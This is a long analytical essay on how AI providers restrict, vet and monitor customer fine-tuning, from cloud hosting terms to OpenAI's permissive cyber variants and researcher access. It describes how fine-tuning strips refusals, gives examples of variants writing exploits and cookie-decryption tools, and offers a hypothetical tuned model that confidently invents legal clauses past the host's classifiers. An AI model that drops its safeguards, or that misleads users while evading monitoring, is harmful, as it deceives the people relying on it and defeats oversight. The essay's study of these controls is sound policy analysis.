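Amazon kept Nova Forge when it wound down most of the Nova family in the summer of 2026, as The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports. In December it went further by publishing the weights of Ergo, a new 1.1-trillion-parameter model for software engineering and agentic work. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, invited people to fine-tune it, modify it and build it into their products. Mike Gualtieri, a Forrester analyst quoted by Herrera, thinks Ergo keeps Amazon in the competition without putting it ahead of anyone. A company in that position has less to lose by sharing a model, and Amazon also earns money when customers rent its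 computers to train one.

AWS can refuse to run a harmful version of Ergo on its servers, but the owner can run it elsewhere. In principle, a developer could build safety behavior that survives further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, records no such safeguards for openly released models such as GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.

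### Who vets whom, and who can stop a harmful model?

The table compares the four services for closed models as they stood in December 2026.

| | Claude on Bedrock | Gemini on Vertex AI | OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Nova Forge |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Developer | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Amazon |
| Host | AWS | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
| Open for training | Nothing; new jobs on Claude 3 Haiku ended in March | Gemini, by supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning | GPT-4.1, by supervised and preference fine-tuning; GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Nova checkpoints from three phases of training |
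| Main condition for customers | A request during the preview; later an AWS account | A Google Cloud account | Approval for GPT-5 | A subscription request and $100,000 a year |
| Does the developer see how customers use the model? | No | Google is also the host | No, Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs | Only through automated checks |

People sometimes describe this kind of access as fine-tuning through a vetted cloud partner. The only published sign of vetting between companies concerns the host, although the phrase suggests that somebody has checked the customer. Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, so customers can run Claude inside their own data centers. AWS installs and operates the machines, while the customer provides the building and the power. Interested organizations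 include Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company.

It makes sense for Anthropic to insist on these security requirements, because Claude's weights will sit in buildings that belong to neither Anthropic nor AWS, and a thief who copied them could fine-tune Claude without any restrictions. But a host that meets the requirements may still be unable to recognize a harmful training job or tuned model. In this case the customer also decides who else may use the machines, such as other agencies in a government program or research partners in the same industry.

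Google and Amazon host Gemini and Nova themselves, so they have no partner to vet. OpenAI's long, close partnership with Microsoft does not show that OpenAI has tested how well Microsoft's checks work.

The scrutiny a customer gets depends more on the product than on the platform. AWS specialists worked with each company in the Claude program of early 2024, and Nova customers need an account manager's approval to loosen the content rules. But in October 2025, AWS opened all of Bedrock's models for ordinary use by default to any account with the correct permissions, which the customer's own administrator grants. Haiku tuning had already opened in a similar way when its preview ended. Knowing that a product is sold only through Bedrock is therefore little help in judging whether a customer was reviewed.

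The host runs the servers, so it is in the best position to stop a tuned model that turns out to be harmful. Microsoft can refuse to deploy a model, and it can screen the prompts and outputs of models it does deploy. AWS looks for abuse of deployed Nova Forge models with automatic classifiers that sort content into harmful categories. AWS states in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* that no human reviews or has access to users' prompts or the model's answers.

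This is good for confidentiality, and the law firm would probably insist on something like it, but it also means that no employee can look at a doubtful case. A classifier can recognize a threat or a sexual description fairly reliably, but the text alone may not be enough to tell whether a polite letter asking a pensioner to confirm bank details is fraud or ordinary business.

The developer has weaker tools. Amazon states that the companies whose models run on Bedrock have no access to customer content, so Anthropic could not have found a harmful version of Claude 3 Haiku by monitoring its use. It would have had to rely on AWS or outside complaints. Anthropic did have some control over the base model, because the developer decides when a model on Bedrock enters the Legacy state and sets its price for the final months. But retirement normally takes at least six months and affects every customer,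 so it is useless against a single harmful model. The contract between the two companies may let Anthropic act faster.

AWS's *Responsible use* calls safety for Nova a shared responsibility between AWS and its customers. This is reasonable, since only the customer knows what the model is for and can test it on real work. Sharing responsibility works less well when the customer wants a harmful model or does not know what to test for.

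Suppose the law firm had tuned Claude 3 Haiku in 2025, and the model had begun to invent lease clauses and insist they were real when a lawyer asked. Anthropic would know best how an honest Claude should behave, but it could not see the conversations. AWS's servers would process them, but a classifier for harmful content isn't designed to flag a calm, false statement about a service charge. Only the lawyers could notice the problem, and they would have to compare the model's answers with the leases.

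## Which customers get deeper access, and how are they vetted?

Most cloud customers can start a training job without speaking to anyone. Developers have worked much more closely with a few organizations, first checking who they were and then lending them researchers or giving them a version of the model that the public cannot use.

### Custom Models and assisted fine-tuning

OpenAI offered the deepest access through Custom Models, a program it launched alongside GPT-4 fine-tuning in November 2023. A dedicated group of its researchers would adapt GPT-4 to a customer's field by changing every step of training, from further pretraining on specialized text to custom reinforcement learning. OpenAI admitted only selected organizations and aimed the program at those with billions of tokens of their own data "at minimum". The law firm's 600 leases come to about 1.8 million tokens, so it would need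 more than 330,000 leases to reach one billion.

OpenAI promised Custom Models customers that it would not offer their finished model to anyone else, train other models with it or reuse their data. It published no price and said only that the program would be "very limited (and expensive)" at first. The $10 million figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client* is for a later consulting service, in which OpenAI's engineers adapt models such as GPT-4o to a client's data and build applications around them. It is therefore at best a rough guide to what Custom Models cost.

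In April 2024, after meeting dozens of interested customers, OpenAI added a lighter option called assisted fine-tuning. OpenAI's technical staff help the customer prepare data and build tests, and can use training settings and adapter methods that the ordinary service does not offer. SK Telecom, which also tuned Claude through AWS, spent several weeks with OpenAI adapting GPT-4 to customer service in Korean. The quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, recognition of what callers wanted improved by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI compared the tuned model only with ordinary GPT-4, so these figures do not show how much the staff's help added beyond what SK Telecom might have achieved with the ordinary fine-tuning service.

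Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, went through the full program. It wanted a model that could answer a client's question from American case law and cite its sources. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried the public fine-tuning service and a system that looks up relevant documents, but neither was adequate for such open-ended research. OpenAI and Harvey then added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware cases and later covering the whole United States. Harvey's lawyers explained to the researchers how case law research works, and the final stage of training used feedback from attorneys.

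Harvey tested the custom model with attorneys at 10 of the largest law firms, who compared its answers with GPT-4's side by side and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said this was usually because its answers were longer and more complete. That is useful in legal research, but readers may also prefer longer answers just for their length. OpenAI also reported 83% more factual responses. If that means the share of answers that were factual rose by 83%, GPT-4's share was at most about 55%, which would have made it easy to beat. This comparison was also with ordinary GPT-4, and Harvey published no score for the cheaper methods it had tried first.

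OpenAI mentioned no safety tests for custom models in either announcement. Its researchers worked closely enough with each customer that they would probably have noticed a harmful purpose. But they also changed post-training, so how well a custom model refused harmful requests depended on how well they rebuilt it.

OpenAI has since launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to place more of its engineers inside customers' organizations. OpenAI describes their job as finding where AI can help most and redesigning a customer's work around it. This may not require changing a model's weights.

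### How organization verification works

Smaller customers go through a much lighter check. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organization verification for some of its most advanced models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reports that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use. A month later, OpenAI extended the requirement to reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, which cost $100 per hour of training, according to VentureBeat.

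ax Inc.'s *OpenAI API Organization Authentication* describes the steps in 2025. A member of the organization opens its general settings on OpenAI's website and scans a code that moves the process to a smartphone. The phone's camera then photographs a government identity document and the person's face. The person named on the document has to do this in person. For the cyber program described below, Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, notes that an outside company, Persona, processes the photographs.

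OpenAI now also has a business check, and it may require either check or both. A business must give its exact legal name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant may act for it. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the review may compare these with official records and screen the business for compliance and other risks. OpenAI can then approve the application, decline it or ask for more information. Some models and programs require a separate review even after approval.

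An identity check confirms that a real person with a valid document is behind an account, and shows which country issued the document. It also makes returning after a ban harder, since each person can verify only one account or organization. The rule was looser in 2025, when each document could be used for one verification every 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the analyst firm Forrester expected that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and those based in rogue countries, and to tie each developer to a single client organization, two purposes that an ID serves fairly well.

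An identity check reveals very little about intent. A researcher training a model to recognize phishing emails and a criminal training one to write them can both hold valid passports. The business check goes a little further because OpenAI may ask about the organization's activities and planned use, but the applicant supplies the answers. A registration record can confirm that a company exists, and perhaps that it sells security software, but not what an employee will upload next month or whether someone has stolen that employee's password. To learn about purpose, a provider has to look at the training data, the graders, or how the customer uses the model.

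### Models that the developer tunes for chosen customers

A developer can also do the specialized training itself and offer the provider-tuned variant to selected customers. This can serve some of the same purposes as customer fine-tuning, but the developer controls the training, including the choice of examples and which refusals to weaken. The developer also tests the model before release, and one thoroughly tested variant can serve thousands of people, whereas a fine-tuning service has to assess a new model for each job.

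| Arrangement | Who decides what the model learns | What the customer receives |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Self-serve fine-tuning | Customer, within the provider's rules | Use of its own tuned version |
| Assisted fine-tuning | Customer, with OpenAI's staff | Use of its own tuned version |
| Custom Models | OpenAI's researchers, with the customer | Exclusive use of a heavily retrained model |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic, after feedback from agencies | Use of a variant reserved for classified work |
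| Daybreak Blue | No extra training | A general model with fewer filters |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | Use of a more permissive variant shared with other approved customers |

Only the first three arrangements involve fine-tuning for a particular customer. The other three give an organization access to an unusual model but may not let the organization train it on its own data.

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for U.S. national security agencies. Only people who work in classified environments may use them, and *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that they can run in top secret ones. Anthropic used feedback from its government customers to build the models. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025) lists better understanding of intelligence and defense documents,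 stronger performance in important languages and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. The models also refuse less when they work with classified information.

An ordinary model may reject a document because it carries secrecy markings, which would make the model useless to an analyst who handles such documents all day. Weakening that refusal is sensible for these users. Anthropic stated that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not publish the results with the announcement. Those results could differ from the other models' results, and outsiders cannot try the Claude Gov models.

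### OpenAI's cyber program

OpenAI has described its cybersecurity variants in much more detail. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who defend computer systems. Security work suits this kind of program because defenders often need the same things attackers do. For example, a defender may have to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the original flaw) to check that a repair works.

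In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. The model can also help analysts check compiled programs for malicious behavior without the source code.

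A comparison from May shows what each level of access allows. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The standard version refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. The specially trained GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for running it against a live website and tried the tool on the practice server. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this variant mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

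OpenAI reorganized the program in August under the name Daybreak. Approved customers at the lower level, Daybreak Blue, use general models without the separate filters that normally block suspicious security requests. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained models. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often each model carried out requests from an internal set of advanced tasks, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer:

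- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5%.
- The same model with Daybreak Blue access completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier variant, completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these tasks because the general model had learned to refuse without them, so OpenAI had to retrain it. The test set is OpenAI's own and consists of the kinds of request the variant was meant to accept, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how useful Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work. It does show how completely a developer can reverse refusals in a chosen field.

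In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets around the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had refused. Both a thief and a tester hired to check a company's laptops could use such a tool.

The variant beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. It also did worse on a harder exploit test when limited to 300 steps. OpenAI's staff used the variant on real software and found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs website code, which they reported to Google. They also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let an attacker gain higher privileges.

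Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI tested whether the extra training had made the model dangerous enough to reach "Critical", the top cyber level in its safety framework. It concluded that the model remained one level below, at "High", like the model it was based on. A company running an ordinary fine-tuning service would struggle to repeat that assessment for every customer's model. OpenAI delayed publishing the system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, until after customers could use the model. Outsiders therefore could not check at launch whether weakening refusals in one field had affected the model's honesty or its acceptance of oversight.

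OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards bring added risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It paid more attention to misalignment in the next variant, which it released with a system card on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

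OpenAI had begun a similar program for life scientists, which it announced in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. The program offered a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefense. It, too, let customers use the model but not train it.

### How OpenAI vets cyber users

An individual who wants Daybreak access must be at least 18 and applies for the Blue level first. OpenAI then weighs identity and other signs of trust, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. Since September 1, 2026, it has also required every individual member to use a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. The key makes it much harder for someone else to take over an approved account.

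A company's administrator must submit its application. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise and the defensive work it plans to do. Governments use a separate form. Daybreak Red requires another approval. Every Red organization may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but access to GPT-6 Cyber is not automatic, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Members have to confirm in a legal statement that their work is authorized, and OpenAI monitors how they use the models. OpenAI learns more about intent from a professional explanation beforehand and a record of behavior afterwards than it would from an identity check alone. It still acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

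The explanation and the record are less useful when users reach OpenAI's models through another company. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict its permissive models on outside platforms, where it can see less about who the user is and why they are asking. It has still allowed some approved partners to build the cyber models into their own security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI can vet Accenture, one of the firms it is working with, more easily than it can vet each of Accenture's clients.

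### Access for researchers and evaluators

Security researchers use a permissive model to find faults in other software, but people who look for faults in the model itself may need to train it, examine its internal activity or see how its developer made it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues for this deeper access.

Under black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. If the auditor finds nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or the auditor may not have asked the right question. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. Auditors can then calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, study what the model has learned, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden or are blocked by refusals. Casper and colleagues also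 want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

The fine-tuning experiments support this argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost every harmful request when simply prompted, and Qi and colleagues had to train it to learn how easily that could change. Wang and colleagues could find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI and had access to the model's internal activity. They could not have found it through prompting alone.

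Developers worry that wider access could leak their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors do not necessarily need a copy of the weights. A developer could let them run white-box tools through a secure interface, or have them work at its offices under legal agreements, as auditors in other industries do. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, so that readers do not mistake a day of querying the model for a full examination.

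Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager had made a related proposal in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They looked at what access AI researchers need and recommended that developers build a research API. Approved researchers could use it to fine-tune a model, inspect parts of its internal workings and compare versions, while the weights stay with the developer. The proposal is close to Shevlane's structured access, but it starts from research needs instead of a product. The developer would have to spend money and staff time on the API, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

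Developers have granted this access piece by piece. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before the model's release in 2023, but the center could not fine-tune it. Later that year, Zhan and colleagues received GPT-4 fine-tuning access as part of a safety test. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described letting government testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, try versions of their systems with some safeguards removed. Both companies agreed to this voluntarily, and the testers reported weaknesses for them to fix. The two companies had also tested each other's models that summer, with some outside filters relaxed.

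An evaluator with access to a model without safeguards can measure what it is capable of without first fine-tuning it to stop refusing. But to find out how easily a customer could remove the refusals, or what else changes when someone trains the model on bad medical advice, the evaluator or the developer has to run the training.

Much of what outsiders know about these effects comes from experiments on OpenAI's ordinary commercial fine-tuning service, which Qi and colleagues used without needing approval for their study. OpenAI is now closing that service, which was the closest thing independent researchers had to a research API. A new research group can still train GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, but it cannot repeat the experiments on OpenAI's recent flagship models.

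### Favoritism, secrecy and control over critics

Large customers have had an easier path to the deepest access. Few organizations had the billions of tokens needed for Custom Models, and selected partners were the first to try both reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-5.6-Cyber. In its April 2026 announcement, OpenAI responded to the general complaint about favoritism by promising to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate decisions over time. It said legitimate defenders "large and small" should eventually get advanced tools.

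In September, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software can apply for credits, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee funding or model access. The subsidy could help a small hospital's security team considerably, but it covers models that OpenAI has tuned and does not help a small organization train one on its own data.

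Some preference for large security companies is also defensible. If one of them fixes a flaw in a widely used product, millions of people can benefit. OpenAI openly considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field, but that kind of usefulness is hard to judge by the objective criteria OpenAI promised.

Applicants also complain that they cannot tell how OpenAI decides. On the day organization verification started, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* mocked it as a new way to explain the effects of "unpublished denial criteria", and objected to handing over biometric data that a later bankruptcy or hack could expose. OpenAI now lists common reasons for failure, such as a blurred document or a face that does not match, but it gives no further details about individual decisions, and its staff cannot override the result. Some applicants can try again or appeal,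 but OpenAI does not promise this to everyone.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a fraudster could use a detailed explanation of a rejection to improve a forged application. But secrecy also prevents honest applicants from finding out what went wrong. After its own error disrupted access for some Daybreak users, OpenAI apologized and invited those it had emailed to reapply under its current rules, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. People who lose access through the company's mistake should at least get it back automatically while OpenAI reviews them.

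The objection about critics is more serious because a developer whose permission is needed to study its model closely can choose friendly researchers, limit what they test or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Developers can fairly reply that outsiders with special access have published unwelcome findings. Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI and still reported that fine-tuning removed most of GPT-4's refusals. The developers' work with government testers is further evidence that they will let others look for weaknesses.

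These examples show that researchers with access do not always stay silent. They cannot show whom the developers turned away, or which studies researchers never proposed for fear of losing access. Writing about security work, OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The same reasoning applies to deciding who gets to examine OpenAI. An independent body could choose the researchers and publish the terms, much as Shevlane suggested for access rules in general. The developer would still keep the weights on its own servers.

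## Which reasons best explain the restrictions?

OpenAI told its customers why it was closing its fine-tuning service. Anthropic and Google have explained very little about their limits, so outsiders have to infer most of the motives from what the companies did.

Five explanations are plausible: safety, small gains from fine-tuning over prompting, the cost of computing, protection against copying, and legal exposure. They are hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same decision. A company worried about safety would keep customers from fine-tuning its largest model, and so would a company short of computing power. But each explanation also leads to some predictions that the others don't.

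| Explanation | What the provider would restrict | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Safety | Strong models, and customers whose purpose is unclear, on every channel | Approval process for OpenAI's cyber models; no tuning of its latest flagships | GPT-4o opened to all paid tiers ten months after the first studies of lost refusals |
| Small gains | Models and tasks for which a good prompt does as well | Modest results with GPT-4 in 2023; OpenAI's email of May 2026 | Reinforcement fine-tuning ended too, although it was meant for harder tasks |
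| Cost | Large models, heavy computation, customers who bring in little money | Haiku was the only tunable Claude; OpenAI cut off inactive customers first | Free training tokens in 2024; no tuning of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap new model |
| Copying | Rival developers, and access to answers and reasoning | Hidden chains of thought | OpenAI and Anthropic both offered distillation |
| Legal exposure | Regulated regions and sensitive fields | New rules in Europe and California | Training available in Europe; OpenAI promoted legal and medical uses |

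No single motive explains all the restrictions. Cost and shrinking gains best explain OpenAI's withdrawal in 2026, while safety best explains how it controls access to its cyber models.

OpenAI's rules for winding down the service suggest that its reasons were more commercial than safety-related. The July cutoff applied to customers who had not used a tuned model in 60 days. These customers bring in less money than active ones but are no more dangerous. Active customers could keep training for eight months after the announcement, and OpenAI announced no new checks on their identity or purpose. If it had decided that fine-tuning was too dangerous to sell, it would probably have stopped sooner or vetted the remaining customers more closely.

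Microsoft's behavior supports the same conclusion. It widened access to GPT-5 fine-tuning in the same month that OpenAI closed its own platform to newcomers, and a harmful version of GPT-5 is equally harmful on either company's servers. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft still approves each GPT-5 customer, possibly for safety reasons. The contract between the two companies may also let Microsoft sell the service whether or not OpenAI approves.

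Safety is a much better explanation for restrictions that depend on a customer's purpose and conduct. OpenAI's checks on Daybreak applicants and members take staff time and save no computing power. Safety may also have kept OpenAI from opening its flagship models to fine-tuning, but cost and the missing-reasoning problem would also explain that decision, so it is weak evidence for any of the three.

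### Who pays for idle capacity?

Adapters should make it cheap to host many customers' models. Suppose a base model takes 100 gigabytes of memory and each adapter adds 0.4%, as in the earlier rank-16 example. Fifty separate copies of the model would take 5,000 gigabytes, while one shared copy with 50 adapters would take 120. Sharing also keeps the chips busier, because one customer's requests can fill the gaps between another's.

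Some services have reserved capacity for each customer instead, as AWS did for Claude 3 Haiku. Reserved chips cost the same no matter how many requests they handle. OpenAI charged for tuned models by the token, so it bore the cost of any idle capacity itself. Microsoft passes that cost on to customers through an hourly hosting fee.

Microsoft (2024) lowered that fee to $1.70 an hour for several models from July 2024. In *Hosting Costs?*, a thread on Microsoft's support site, a customer with a tuned GPT-4o quotes the same rate and asks how to pause the charge. A reply explains that the charge can't be paused and continues for as long as the model is deployed.

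For the law firm, the monthly bill would be

cost = hours deployed × $1.70 + leases × token charges per lease

A month has about 730 hours, so constant hosting costs $1,241 a month, not including token charges. This example assumes that the tuned model's token charges are 1 cent per lease.

The alternative is to send each lease to GPT-5.5 with a longer prompt. GPT-5.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the technology publication Every. If the lease and instructions together take 5,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, processing each lease costs 5.5 cents.

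| Leases per month | Tuned model, always deployed | GPT-5.5 with a prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 100 | $1,242 | $5.50 |
| 100,000 | $2,241 | $5,500 |

At 100 leases a month, the firm would pay more than 200 times as much for the tuned model as for prompting GPT-5.5, but at 100,000 it would pay less than half as much. The two options cost the same at about 27,600 leases a month, far more than most law firms handle. If GPT-5.4 could do the job from a prompt at half the price of GPT-5.5, the break-even point would rise to about 71,000.

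The firm could save money by processing its leases in batches. In 2024 Microsoft stored up to 100 undeployed models for free, so the firm could deploy its model for one eight-hour day a month and pay $13.60 for hosting. That is still more than the prompt would cost, and the lawyers would have to wait for the next batch day. If the firm forgot about the deployment, Microsoft would remove it after 15 idle days, by which time the firm would owe $612.

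These are the prices customers pay, not the provider's costs, but they show why a cloud company can be willing to host a rarely used tuned model. It gets paid for the idle hours. OpenAI had no such income when a customer trained a model and then stopped using it.

### When the base model retires

A tuned model also commits the provider to keeping its base model running. An adapter works only with the exact weights it was trained for, so a provider with three remaining customers on an old model still needs chips to hold a full copy of that model in memory. Retiring the base model and all its tuned versions together frees those chips for something newer.

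The customer then has to start again. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's program, which takes little work to create but a lot to keep up to date. The comparison is apt because a new base model may need different settings, and the old test results no longer apply to it. For the law firm, the $135 training fee would be the smallest part of the expense. Checking 200 test leases at five minutes each would alone take its lawyers almost 17 hours.

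How often this happens depends on how long a base model lasts. Under OpenAI's schedule, GPT-4.1 will shut down in January 2027 after 21 months of availability, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. A company that needs several months to prepare data and test a model might get only a year of use from it. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would now be wasted.

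Retirement affects harmless and risky models alike. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that on October 23 it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and of Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two old base models that lack the safety training of its chat models. Saving money and effort explains this better than safety does, because a company acting on safety grounds would have had little reason to treat these models the same.

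Some evidence suggests that computing capacity was also tight. In September 2025 OpenAI warned customers that high load was slowing training jobs, then added capacity and reported a full recovery within a day, according to its *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025). Customers were therefore using the fine-tuning service heavily enough to strain its allotted capacity less than eight months before OpenAI began closing it, though one busy day does not establish a lasting shortage.

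OpenAI probably never opened its small new models to fine-tuning because it no longer expected enough business to justify the engineers, safety tests and customer support that a fine-tuning platform needs, however small the models are. The cost of running the models does not explain the decision on its own, since GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 nano, is presumably cheap to run. OpenAI could have offered supervised fine-tuning of Luna without reasoning, or reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks that suited it.

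### Did demand fall as models improved?

OpenAI's stated reason was that it saw fewer uses for fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions so well. It has not published figures that would let anyone check this. The available numbers are from 2024, when the service was growing. In April of that year, OpenAI reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Six months later it spoke of hundreds of thousands of developers, but the two figures count different things, so they don't show a rate of growth. No comparable count exists for 2025 or 2026.

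OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning in 2025. Sawers reports that it was one of seven lessons in the company's guide to AI for large businesses that year. Either demand fell quickly after that, or OpenAI became less willing to meet it.

Some practitioners agree with OpenAI's account. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for both sellers and users. He recommends giving the model better information and tools instead. Jeremy Howard, who helped develop modern fine-tuning, had argued in October 2023 that nobody knew how to do it properly. Sawers presents OpenAI's withdrawal as the step Howard had called for, but Howard wanted companies to switch from fine-tuning to continued pretraining, which OpenAI did not offer as a replacement. Amazon sells continued pretraining through Nova Forge.

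For small users, the price comparison supports OpenAI's explanation. At 100 leases a month, prompting is much cheaper than using a tuned model, even though GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. The explanation is less convincing for heavy users, who can spread a hosting fee over many requests and save on every token they leave out of the prompt. Demand should therefore have fallen first among occasional customers. OpenAI's 60-day rule fits this pattern, since many of the customers it removed had presumably stopped finding their tuned models useful.

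OpenAI's own limits probably also reduced demand. By May 2026 the newest model it offered for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, was 13 months old. Customers could choose a tuned GPT-4.1 or an ordinary GPT-5.5, but not a tuned GPT-5.5. Many would have chosen the newer model even if fine-tuning had remained just as useful in principle. A fall in demand would then only partly explain the restrictions, because it would also partly result from them.

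To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare a recent model, given the best prompt they could write, with a tuned version of the same model on the same tasks. Approved customers could do this with GPT-5 through Microsoft, but only for tasks that a grader can score. Only OpenAI can do it with OpenAI's current flagship models.

Small gains from fine-tuning therefore plausibly explain part of the restrictions. There is good evidence that gains are small for simple formatting tasks and occasional use. This reason explains the 2023 GPT-4 program better than the 2026 closure, because OpenAI reported a direct comparison between tuned GPT-4 and its base model in 2023.

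### Copying and competition

In their standard terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their services to build competing AI models. The main worry is distillation without permission, which lets a rival copy a strong model's abilities much more cheaply than it could develop them from scratch.

A rival that wants to copy a strong model needs the model's answers, which any customer can get by prompting it from an ordinary account. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the customer uploads data and the provider keeps the resulting weights. A provider that banned fine-tuning but kept selling answers would leave the main route to copying open.

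Fine-tuning could still slightly help a rival trying to copy a model. The rival might train the model to explain its steps at length or to stop refusing certain questions, so that its answers made better training data. But the newest models are the most worth copying, and OpenAI never opened those to ordinary fine-tuning. The added risk from tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in 2026 must have been small, because anyone could pay for better answers from newer models.

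The word "competing" is also vague. A lease checker used inside a law firm hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a company that sells AI coding tools might compete with OpenAI's own. OpenAI did not treat every such company as a rival. It gave Harvey its most extensive customization and used Cosine, a coding company, to advertise GPT-4o fine-tuning. It also encouraged customers to train its smaller models on answers from its larger ones, as long as the copy stayed on its platform. OpenAI seems to object to copies that leave its control, and closing the fine-tuning service does not prevent those.

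Copying can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation attacks, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that those models had not reached potentially harmful levels of ability, while distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Claude 3 Haiku became generally available for fine-tuning about two weeks later. There was little safety or commercial reason to protect an old, weak model from copying, which may help explain why Anthropic let customers fine-tune that one.

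### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic's current framework for managing severe risks, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no rule on whether customers may fine-tune Claude. If safety were the main reason for the restrictions, developers' frameworks would probably include rules about fine-tuning.

Some of Anthropic's general standards would still apply to a fine-tuning service. For models that could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their products will not make customers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would therefore have to argue that customers could not train away the protections, which would be hard given how quickly GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals.

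However, Anthropic also runs separate classifiers on Claude's inputs and outputs, so it does not rely on refusals alone. Fine-tuning Claude would not change these classifiers, so they could still block dangerous requests to a tuned version, though they would help less if the model had become dishonest.

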